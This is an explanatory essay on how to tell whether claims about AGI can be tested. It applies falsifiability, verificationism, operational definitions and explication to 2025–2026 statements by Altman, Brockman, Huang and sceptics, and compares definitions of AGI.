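# How to tell whether a claim about AGI can be tested, and how to write one that can

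## The term AGI and what makes a statement testable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several leading AI companies name AGI as their goal. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and executives have said that it already exists, while others hold that it is a long way off or that the idea makes no sense. Some of these people disagree about what the machines can do, but many just mean different things by "AGI". An outsider cannot tell which is happening until someone says what observation would count against their claim.

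Two statements from 2026 show the difficulty. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified as AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes both phrases from The New Stack's report). In March Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said on a podcast, "I think we've achieved AGI." The host, Lex Fridman, had proposed that AGI meant an AI able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in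 *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*. Huang added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a little-noticed conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud worried about a war machine that could run without people, so he defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He did not require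 consciousness or any other ability that was irrelevant to the work.

The term spread through a separate coinage around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI and needed a better title than "Real AI". Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he wasn't especially fond of the term but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" was unsuitable because the philosopher John Searle had already given it another meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

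The term AGI had no test built into it because its early users only needed it to name a direction for research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. She says some researchers felt that their field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's research.

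The words "general" and "intelligence" do not settle what AGI means. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 definitions of it. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers keep revising such words as new systems appear, so the words do not work as "mass" and "charge" do in physics. The meaning of AGI has changed in this way too. One early test was whether a machine could walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell notes that when machines kept struggling with physical objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks and kept those a person can do at a computer. No definition has authority over the others. In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI had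 arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacked essential faculties.

### False, vague, unfalsifiable, empty

Only statements can be true or false, so only statements can be tested. The word "AGI" can describe a system accurately or inaccurately, as "tall" can a person, but the word itself can't be refuted. The common complaint that AGI is an unfalsifiable concept is therefore mistaken. Some statements that use the word are testable and others are not. Such a statement can have four different problems, which people tend to confuse.

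A statement may be *false* even though nothing is wrong with its wording. "No computer has beaten a reigning world chess champion" could have been true, but it is false because Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

A statement may be *vague*, so that people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it holds. "This model is about as clever as a person" is vague in this way, and so is Legg's informal definition of AGI as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically do. Kahn asks which things, and which people. Vagueness comes in degrees, and even a vague statement usually has clear cases. For example, a pocket calculator does not match people across most mental work on any reading of that phrase.

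A statement is *unfalsifiable* when no possible observation would contradict it. "AGI will exist some day" is unfalsifiable however carefully one defines AGI, because if AGI hasn't appeared by a given year, it could still appear later. The statement could still be shown to be true, by a single machine that meets the definition.

An *empty* claim is worse off. It rules out no observable state of affairs, so its truth or falsity makes no difference that anyone could check. "AGI will come when the technology is ready for it" fits any history at all: if AGI arrives, the technology was ready, and if it does not, the technology is not ready yet. The arrival of AGI would bear out "AGI will exist some day". It would do nothing for the claim about readiness, which would have fitted the absence of AGI equally well. (For someone planning the next ten years the distinction is a fine one, since neither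 claim gives any guidance about those ten years.)

In practice, a claim can have one of these faults without another. Brockman's announcement is vague by his own account, but that does not make it false. Huang's claim, read with Fridman's definition, is specific enough that it could be plainly wrong, but the words that made the headlines did not include the definition and are vague without it. Each fault also needs a different repair. A vague claim needs better wording, a claim about "some day" needs a deadline, and an empty claim needs content that its author never supplied.

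### Verification and why it failed

The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, hoped to separate sense from nonsense by asking how a sentence could be tested. Carl Hempel, who came out of that movement, stated the criterion precisely in his 1950 paper *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*. By this criterion, a sentence makes a meaningful assertion, one that can be true or false, only if it is analytic or self-contradictory (logic and the meanings of its words settle it) or experience could test it, at least in principle. Earlier versions were stricter. Moritz Schlick demanded conclusive verification, and Friedrich Waismann identified the meaning of a statement with the method of its verification.

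This would be a strong objection to talk of AGI. If Brockman could not say how to verify that the AGI era has begun, his sentence would be meaningless and there would be nothing left to argue about.

The strict criterion of verification rules out far too much. "All metals expand when heated" covers every piece of metal, past, present and future, so no finite set of observations can verify it. By that criterion, the laws of physics are meaningless. Schlick more or less accepted this, and said that a law of nature is not properly a statement but a prescription for forming statements. Popper objected in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that the positivists, in their anxiety to get rid of metaphysics, had got rid of natural science along with it.

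The strict criterion also has a problem with negation. Producing one AGI would verify "an AGI exists somewhere, at some time", but verifying "no AGI exists anywhere, at any time" would require searching the whole universe forever. Under the criterion, the claim that AGI exists is therefore meaningful and its denial is meaningless, which is absurd, because anyone who understands a sentence also understands its negation. The criterion also seems to fail its own test, since it is neither a truth of logic nor something an experiment could check. Its defenders could call it a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", but others could then choose not to adopt it.

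Philosophers then proposed weaker versions of the criterion. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap required only that a sentence be confirmable or testable, and he discussed several requirements of different strength. But loosening the criterion admitted nonsense again. If a sentence counts as meaningful whenever it helps to yield a prediction, any gibberish qualifies, because you can combine it with "if that is so, this thermometer will read 20 degrees" to predict a reading. Philosophers never found a version that admitted all of science and excluded all gibberish.

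### Falsifiability

Karl Popper shared the logical positivists' interest in testing but rejected their theory of meaning. He wanted to know which statements belong to empirical science. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. More generally, if a theory T implies a prediction P, and P turns out false, then T is false. If P turns out true, T may still be false. Popper therefore proposed to count a system of statements as empirical only if experience could refute it. He writes that "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical and "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not. He added that the more a statement rules out, the more information it conveys about the world.

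Supporting evidence is easy to find by comparison. Popper's essay *Science as Falsification* gives the example of astrology, which has a "stupendous mass of empirical evidence" from horoscopes and biographies but still does not meet scientific standards. Passing an easy test also counts for little. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has put this in statistical terms as severe testing, in which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have exposed any flaw. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) uses the idea to check whether an algorithm for university admissions is really predicting something it should not, such as an applicant's gender. OpenAI's launch video, in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, was not a severe test, because companies seldom publish videos in which their models fail.

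Applied to AGI, Popper's asymmetry favours the side one might not expect. A sceptic who says "no machine will ever do X" has made a falsifiable claim, provided that X is clear, because a single machine can sink it. An enthusiast who says "some machine will do X one day" has not. A deadline removes the asymmetry: once 2030 is over, "some machine will do X by the end of 2030" has either come true or failed. (Forecasts that state a probability are a further case, since no single outcome contradicts "70%".)

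Popper also saw that a determined person can always avoid refutation by adding a hypothesis after the event, changing a definition, or refusing to accept the observation. He admitted that these moves are logically permissible, and answered that the rules of scientific method must exclude them. Whether a claim can be refuted therefore depends partly on how its holders respond to the result. Musser writes that after each advance, in chess, in Go and then with chatbots, the AI field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it.

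Changing a definition is sometimes justified, though. People who once thought championship chess required general intelligence learned from Deep Blue that it doesn't, and they were right to change their minds. The honest way to change a definition is to say that the old claim failed and then make a new one.

### A claim and the assumptions around it

A failed prediction does not by itself show that a theory is false. Popper himself writes that scientists deduce predictions from a theory with the help of other statements they already accept. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it from physics to all human knowledge in 1951, so it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis. In symbols, the prediction P follows from the theory T together with background assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ. If P fails, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ must be false,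 but logic alone does not show which.

When a prediction fails, it is fair to keep the theory and blame another assumption, as long as the replacement assumption can be tested separately. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers proposed another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan. They could test both proposals by looking for the planet with a telescope. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's orbit.

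Tests of AI often depend on assumptions of this kind. "This model reasons as well as a law graduate" implies a good score on the bar exam only if the questions were not in the model's training data and the exam measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. A believer can blame a low score on clumsy instructions, and a sceptic can attribute a high one to leaked questions. Mitchell warns that benchmarks such as the bar exam do not distinguish a machine that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly, so the sceptic may well have a point. Both people may be honest, but if they wait for the score before naming the assumption at fault, the exam cannot change either person's mind.

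### Operational definitions

The physicist Percy Bridgman focused on the meaning of words rather than of statements. Einstein had shown that "simultaneous", a word physicists thought they understood, has no definite application until one says how an observer would establish that two events are simultaneous. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) drew the general lesson that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". To know what length is, one has to know how to measure it. One way is to lay a rod end to end along an object and count how many times it fits. On this view, Newton's absolute time is meaningless because no procedure measures it.

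Operational definitions have a clear appeal for AGI. Fridman's billion-dollar company test is a loose operational definition. So is the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if a judge reading its typed conversation cannot reliably tell it from a person.

Physicists can measure the length of a moving tram by boarding it with a measuring rod, but they can't board a star or a speeding particle, so they use a different procedure for those. Because Bridgman defined a concept by the operations used to measure it, he accepted the awkward consequence that the two procedures make two concepts, and that strictly each should have its own name.

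That concession became a standing objection. If every procedure creates its own concept, a new thermometer measures something different from the old one and so cannot be more accurate. Likewise, two tests for AGI could never contradict each other, because they would be about different things. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had some sympathy with the approach, wrote that Bridgman's word "synonymous" cannot be taken literally and that no satisfactory substitute was available (Skinner, in *Cumulative Record*). Many physicists advocated operationalism at first (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009), but most philosophers now reject it.

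The history of Turing's test supports the objection. Kahn recounts that in 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman officially passed a live competition without coming near most human mental skills. If "intelligent" had meant only "able to pass the test", the chatbot would have counted as intelligent. Critics blamed the test instead, which makes sense only if they already meant something else by the word.

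A more modest version of Bridgman's theory is still defensible. An operational definition can state which procedure decides whether a term applies without claiming that the procedure captures the term's whole meaning. Bridgman's demand for separate names is also good advice even for people who reject his theory, and Nguyen suggests nearly the same for "intelligence". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about whether today's systems are intelligent. Hinton believes that language models are intelligent and understand what they read, while LeCun has said that AI systems are less smart than a house cat. Nguyen thinks that much of the conflict arises because they are considering different facets of intelligence, and that a separate word for each facet would make such disputes easier to untangle. Separate words would not end the disputes, because whether a given model can plan,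 for instance, would still be a question of fact.

### Explication

Somebody still has to choose the procedure, and some choices are better than others. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the positivist Rudolf Carnap described a way to choose well, which he called "explication". It means replacing a loose concept with one that is sharper and suits a particular purpose. For example, ordinary speakers used to count whales as fish, and zoologists replaced that concept of fish with a narrower one that excludes whales and supports many more general truths about the animals it covers. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to stand in for it, to have exact rules of use, to be fruitful, meaning that it supports many general truths, and to be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

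An explication is judged by how useful it is, not by whether it is correct. Zoologists made the word "fish" more useful for zoology without showing that its everyday use was mistaken. Similarly, there may be no answer to what AGI really means, but we can answer whether a definition is a good stand-in for AGI when planning for job losses. Gubrud's 1997 definition looks sensible by this standard. He wanted to know when armies and arms factories could do without people, so he included piloting and battle planning and left out consciousness. A school system deciding what to teach would want a different list of abilities.

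The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that this changes the subject, because a person puzzled by an everyday concept gets an answer about a different one. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred jobs, but that certain jobs need a finer tool. Both points apply to AGI. Defining the term more precisely makes a claim testable, but the testable claim may not be quite the one that people who asked about AGI cared about.

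### What a listener may expect

An untestable statement can still be meaningful. Popper insisted that falsifiability draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it", and he credited speculative ideas that nobody could yet test, such as atomism, with helping science advance. People likewise understand the untestable statement "AGI will exist some day". It may be true, and a company can organise decades of work around it.

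Asking what difference a statement's truth would make is more useful than asking whether the statement has a meaning. Hempel (1976), in *Empiricist criteria of cognitive significance*, connects the testability criterion with the American pragmatists' maxim that a difference must make a difference to be a difference. The maxim has all the problems described above as a theory of meaning, but it works well as a question to ask a speaker: what would a listener who accepts the statement expect to see that a listener who rejects it would not?

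With Fridman's definition attached, Huang's claim is fairly definite. It implies that existing AI should be able to build a business worth $1 billion, if only briefly, so years of serious but failed attempts would count against it. In the same interview, Huang also put the odds that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero, which one success would refute. Brockman's claim that the AGI era has begun is much less definite. Someone who agrees with it and someone who rejects it may expect exactly the same of Astra, down to which contracts it will format correctly and which it will get wrong. Brockman may have meant something more, but a listener would have to ask him what.

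## How to tell whether a claim about AGI says anything

A listener who does get to question a speaker can work through this list in order:

1. What would the speaker accept as showing the claim wrong?
2. Whose definition of AGI is the speaker using, and is it written down?
3. Is there a date?
4. Is the claim about the world, or about the speaker's state of mind?
5. Would two people who disagree about AGI expect different events?

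The first question on the list is what the speaker would accept as showing the claim is wrong, because a good answer makes the other questions quick to answer. The answer has to come from the speaker rather than a critic, since someone who means to explain away every result will never accept being wrong, however clear the wording. A useful answer names an event that the speaker thinks could happen but does not expect. "I'd be wrong if it turned out not to be AGI" only repeats the claim. Usually nobody can ask the speaker, because the claim was made in a talk or a headline. The other questions matter more then, since a reader can try to answer them from the text.

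A definition helps if other people could read it before the speaker made the claim. It needn't be technical. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell jokes and hold their own in office politics. Anyone could check whether a machine was greasing cars. A written definition can still be too vague to settle much. OpenAI has described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans, smarter at what, and with the help of which tools.

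Dates are simpler. "AGI is here" is about the present and needs no further date, but a claim about the future does.

To tell whether a statement is about the world or only about the speaker's mind, you can delete the opening words about belief or feeling and ask whether the speaker would still assert the rest. Often they would, since "I think" may only be polite. Stated doubt can also be informative, because a forecaster who admits to being 70% sure tells you more than one who admits no doubt. But if nothing is left after the deletion, or the speaker would disown what is left, the statement is only about the speaker's mind.

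Two people who disagree about AGI can each write down what they expect to see over the next couple of years, then cross out whatever appears on both lists. If nothing is left, they disagree only about what the word means. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks this is now the usual case. Her essay *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* gives the example of three people who use the term differently. One means o3 (an OpenAI model from 2025) with some software tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. Asked when AGI will arrive, they could answer "already here", "not for years" and "perhaps never" while expecting exactly the same products next year.

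### Altman's sentence of January 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in "Reflections", a post on his personal blog, "We are now confident we know how to ..." News outlets around the world reported the sentence.

"We are now confident" describes the state of mind of people at OpenAI. Refuting it would require evidence that they had serious doubts, perhaps from internal emails. "Confident" has no number attached, so it could mean 60% or 99%. The only date in the sentence is "now", which refers to when they were confident, so the sentence gives no date for AGI.

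Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That could be true even if its method never worked, because people can be confident and mistaken. If he had written only "we know how to build AGI", the method's failure would have proved him wrong, because people can only know how to do something if their method works.

"Know how" is also elastic. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, took it to mean that OpenAI had a roadmap but not yet a machine. A builder who knows how to build a house can usually tell you what it will cost and roughly when you can move in, and Altman's sentence has neither figure. The most interesting reading is that OpenAI needed no further scientific discovery, only more chips, data and engineering. That reading has content. Someone who rejected it would expect the company to get stuck until a new idea came along. (One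 would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new idea, since every large engineering project produces hundreds of small ones.)

"AGI as we have traditionally understood it" refers to a definition without giving it, so journalists had to supply their own, and their definitions differed. Time used OpenAI's historical definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI thinks it knows how to build artificial general intelligence* explained AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a wide range of fields. Fortune (2025) described it as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that did two-thirds of all paid work better than people do, but could not learn to write a decent novel, might well be AGI by the definition in Time but would not be by the one in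 Fortune.

Time's choice is the fairest to Altman because OpenAI had published that definition in its charter. But he didn't cite the charter, and OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. The word "traditionally" also allows for a newer definition that the company has kept private.

Combining the best readings gives something like "OpenAI's present methods, with more computing power and no new discoveries, will produce highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is a real claim because it could be false, although it still needs a date. But Altman did not write it, and he might not have agreed to it.

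The sentence in "Reflections" gave no date for AGI, so readers supplied their own. Two weeks later, Fortune reported rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, and Altman was telling fans to cut their expectations "100x". He didn't have to retract the sentence, because it was compatible with AGI arriving the next month or in 2060.

The next sentence in the post does include a year and events outside OpenAI's offices. Altman wrote that OpenAI believed "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025 and "materially change" what companies produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself.) But the sentence has two hedges, "we believe" and "may", and "may" makes the claim impossible to prove wrong. If no agent had joined any workforce in 2025, Altman could have replied that he had only said it might happen.

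Without the hedges, the sentence is a prediction that in 2025 the first AI agents will join the workforce and materially change the output of companies. Parts of it are still vague. Altman himself put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, presumably because he didn't mean it literally. "First" suggests that a handful of agents would be enough, and "materially" could mean a 1% change in output or a 20% one. Still, someone who rejected the prediction would have expected company output in 2025 to be much the same as it would have been without agents, and there are company records to examine. Ordinary editing would make this sentence checkable, but Altman would have to decide what he meant by the more famous sentence before it.

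### The announcements of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to the briefing report that Siegler quotes. His wording was more guarded than the slogan that came out of it, but he apparently also accepts the plain claim that "we are now in the AGI era", since he closed the briefing by welcoming reporters to it. However, an era has no sharp beginning and no conditions that must be met to enter it, and his description of AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" doesn't provide either. He also remarked that no contract depended on the term any more.

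His other remark at the briefing was better. If people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, Information Age quotes him as saying, "I think it's going to be about this time". This is a forecast, with a rough date, of what people will say in 2028. A pollster could ask a few hundred AI researchers in September 2028 whether AGI has been created and, if so, when. If most of them answer "not yet" or "2023", Brockman was wrong. Siegler doubts that people will ever look back on a single moment when everything changed, so he and Brockman expect different results. The poll's weakness is that it would measure how people use a word. If AI companies spend two years calling their products AGI, researchers may adopt that usage.

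Brockman had been even more careful before the launch. In an interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson (Thompson (2026), in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*), he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, as Bu (2026) reports in Chinese in *OpenAI President: Astra is the first model "trained on 100,000 GPUs"*. One could again test this by asking people. It would help to know which model counts as the next one, because OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

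These qualifications wore off as the news travelled. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, kept one of them and reported OpenAI's view that Astra *likely* marks the onset of AGI. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, has none. Anyone who wants to test a claim should therefore go back to the speaker's own words, or they may end up refuting a headline writer. (Speakers know how headlines work, of course. Siegler predicted on the day that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era", and it is hard to believe that OpenAI hadn't thought of this.)

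Days after the launch, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. His claim is about the world, in the present tense and without hedges, so it does well on two of the five questions. But it doesn't define AGI, and his earlier statement makes it hard to guess which definition he meant. In March he had said that AGI was already achieved, going by Fridman's billion-dollar company test. It couldn't then arrive in September unless "arrived" meant "reached the public" or Huang had changed his definition.

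A claim that AGI has arrived can be more informative than this. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who also declared that AGI is here but explained what he meant. For Sloan, the key word is "general". Earlier landmark systems each had one purpose, such as playing Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold), whereas training language models produced something with a vast range of uses. His claim would have been false if language models had turned out to be good only at completing text. It is also a fairly modest claim, and Toner, who wants to retire the term "AGI", agrees with its substance. She writes that the first ChatGPT, in 2022, was clearly general in some meaningful way. We can't infer from Sloan's claim whether to expect mass unemployment, and he doesn't suggest that we can.

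The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* (2025) reported Altman's concession that AGI was not a "super-useful term". Around the time of the Astra launch, he went further on the podcast *Sources*, calling it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. These remarks undercut his colleague's announcement, though they don't contradict "Reflections", where Altman had at least pointed to OpenAI's own traditional meaning. If the term is as poorly defined as he thinks, so is the claim that "we are now in the AGI era", and a listener can reasonably ask OpenAI to restate that claim without using "AGI".

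OpenAI could easily have done so. At the same briefing, Brockman said that Astra can fill out forms and move through spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed. One can test that by timing Astra and office workers on the same tasks. He also called a benchmark named ARC-AGI-3 "saturated", meaning that the best scores have little room left to rise, and the foundation that runs the benchmark publishes the results. The foundation called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. So the launch included several claims that could have turned out false, but the one in the headlines was the hardest to check.

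### Sceptics and "true" intelligence

Sceptics should face the same questions. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This is a good start because Walsh specifies the machine and the child's age, but he would need to add a deadline and exclude tasks that require hands. A larger problem is that he and Brockman may both be right. Walsh was doubting that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities. A machine could outperform people at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter, and still fail at something that any eight-year-old finds easy.

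Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI either, on the grounds that there is "no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. That is a fair reason to reject OpenAI's announcement as unsupported. It does not support the claim that Astra is not AGI, because that claim also needs a stable definition.

The claim that no machine will ever have "true" intelligence can be empty, even though it sounds bold and a single machine would seem to refute it. In practice, when a machine does something that people used to think required intelligence, the sceptic replies that the task can't have required *true* intelligence. Philosophers call this the "no true Scotsman" move, after a man who insists that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when shown one who did, replies that no *true* Scotsman would. Used this way, "true" means "whatever machines don't have", and the claim is empty because someone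 who holds it can agree with the keenest enthusiast about everything that any machine will do.

Some sceptics do mean something definite by "true intelligence". According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, some people argue that it is more or less the same as sample efficiency, the ability to learn a new skill from few examples. The essay notes that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have logged millions. The sceptic's claim then becomes something like "no machine will learn to drive safely from 100 hours of practice", which engineers can try to prove wrong. The two sides would disagree about what to count as practice, because the teenager arrives at the first lesson with some sixteen years of experience in seeing and moving, and it seems only fair to let the machine have some earlier training too. But they could settle that in advance.

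Others say that some task needs self-awareness. The blog Astral Codex Ten answers them with a bet that computers without self-awareness will manage the task too, whatever it is. To accept the bet, a sceptic has to name a task, and if they can't think of one, their claim wasn't about what machines can do.

In a discussion on the same blog, a reader argues that today's learning systems can do amazing things but will never lead to AGI, much as a tube of gunpowder will never take anyone into space. He adds that this can't be proved. He is right, but the claim is still testable, because given a definition of AGI, a single system of the kind he dismisses could refute it. Another reader objects that gunpowder can't invent a better explosive, whereas a good enough neural network could perhaps invent a better network. That objection makes AI's role in building AI worth watching. At the Astra launch,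 OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Supervising training is part of making AI, but it is well short of inventing a better kind of network.

One version of the "true intelligence" claim is deliberately about experience rather than behaviour. It holds that a machine could do everything a person does and still understand nothing, because it would have no experience. This is an old and serious position in philosophy, and it affects how people ought to treat such machines. No benchmark score counts against it, so nobody can use it to reassure a translator about next year's work. A sceptic who offers that reassurance is again predicting what machines will do, and should state the prediction.

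### What a vague claim can still tell a listener

A statement that fails all five questions may still be worth hearing because it can show what the speaker intends. When Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), he was describing a plan. Brockman's "mission concept" also describes an intention, since a mission is something to work towards and can't be true or false. Actions show how serious the intention is. The Irish Times put the computing deals that Altman signed in 2025 at $1 trillion, and few people would sign such deals for a goal they think impossible. The deals are stronger evidence that he believes the goal is possible than that he is right.

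A vague claim may also be evidence that the speaker knows something private. In January 2025 OpenAI was still testing o3, so Altman had seen things that his readers had not. The more likely he was to express confidence whatever he had seen, the less it should have moved them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener sees a 20% chance that an AI company has found a workable route to AGI, and that its chief executive would announce confidence 90% of the time if it had and 60% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 20% to about 27%. If the executive would make the announcement only 5% of the time without a route, the multiplier is 18, and the probability rises from 20% to about 82%.

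Executives who need to raise money have reason to sound confident in either case, so the smaller change is probably more realistic. By the same reasoning, Altman's plea to lower expectations was informative because it went against his interest in seeming close to the goal.

The weakest hints are second-hand. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* describes believers in San Francisco repeating "What did Ilya see?" and "Feel the AGI". The question suggests that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw something momentous in the lab. He may have, but most people who repeat it don't know what he saw, and would go on repeating it if he had seen nothing.

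Geoffrey Irving defends vague terms on more principled grounds. He is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, and was previously chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. In June 2026 he compared AGI to the destination of a road trip. A vague destination is clear enough from far away, and becomes open to dispute only as you get close.

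*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar comparison. People who live far from New York can easily agree to go there on holiday and buy the tickets. As the trip gets closer, they start to ask whether they meant the state or the city, then Brooklyn or Broadway, and eventually which theatre and which seats. The post concludes that today's quarrels over whether AGI has been achieved show how close it is.

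The comparison explains why a vague term served researchers well for years. If two definitions of AGI are both about thirty years from being met, and only two years apart, hardly any decision depends on which one you choose. The choice starts to affect nearly every decision once machines have met one definition but not the other.

The post's conclusion is much less secure. One reader replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, which by the same logic would mean it is near. People can argue forever about the details of something that never happens, so disagreement is poor evidence of closeness unless there is other evidence too. There is plenty of other evidence for AI, but then the conclusion rests on that evidence rather than on the disagreement. The comparison also works only if the possible destinations are close together, like the theatres on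 Broadway, and Toner's three meanings of AGI are not. They range from systems like o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, to a machine with human consciousness, which may not lie on the same road at all. She concludes that "AGI" no longer indicates even a rough direction.

Irving and Toner disagree less than it seems. Irving defends talk about AGI when it is still far off, and Toner thinks it no longer is. Neither view helps someone who claims that AGI has arrived, because the details matter most at that point. A traveller who lands at Newark airport, in New Jersey, may tell friends at home that she has reached New York, but a friend waiting for her outside a Broadway theatre will want to know exactly where she is.

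In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving says that people may still be bickering about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent model, even inside the company that trains it. If so, the amount of bickering doesn't indicate how far away superintelligence is. His own forecast is fairly definite. He thinks superintelligence will most likely come within two to three years, though it could take ten. The main uncertainty, he says, is whether AI will get good at fuzzy tasks, such as planning and judgement, as well as at tasks with answers that a computer can check. Someone who disagrees with him on this point should expect progress on fuzzy tasks to stall while progress on checkable tasks continues rapidly. Irving would like to see progress on the fuzzy tasks plotted on a public website, and says he doesn't know of one that does this.

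## Choosing a definition of AGI

The same machine can count as AGI under one published definition but not under another. Most definitions belong to one of four families, based on what they measure. Economic definitions look at the paid work a system can do. Performance definitions look at how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them compared with people. Psychometric definitions use scores on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. The fourth family, which goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet, measures how efficiently a system learns something new.

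GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for definitions of AGI. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a researchers' association, compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that people have proposed since Turing. It noted that no test is generally accepted. Some of the proposed tests had no result for Astra, and for one of these, Turing's imitation game, the society used evidence from earlier GPT models instead.

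### The blanks in "better than humans at most work"

Defining AGI as "AI that is better than humans at most work" leaves several details open, and whether a system qualifies depends on how one specifies them.

A definition of AGI that compares a system with humans needs to specify which humans. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as adults who are literate and fluent in English for a test of English writing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, prefers a demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. For specialised skills, these two groups set very different standards. Most adults can't write a computer program, so the median score of a representative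 sample on a programming test would be close to zero. Even a weak AI programmer would beat that score, but beating the median professional programmer would be much harder.

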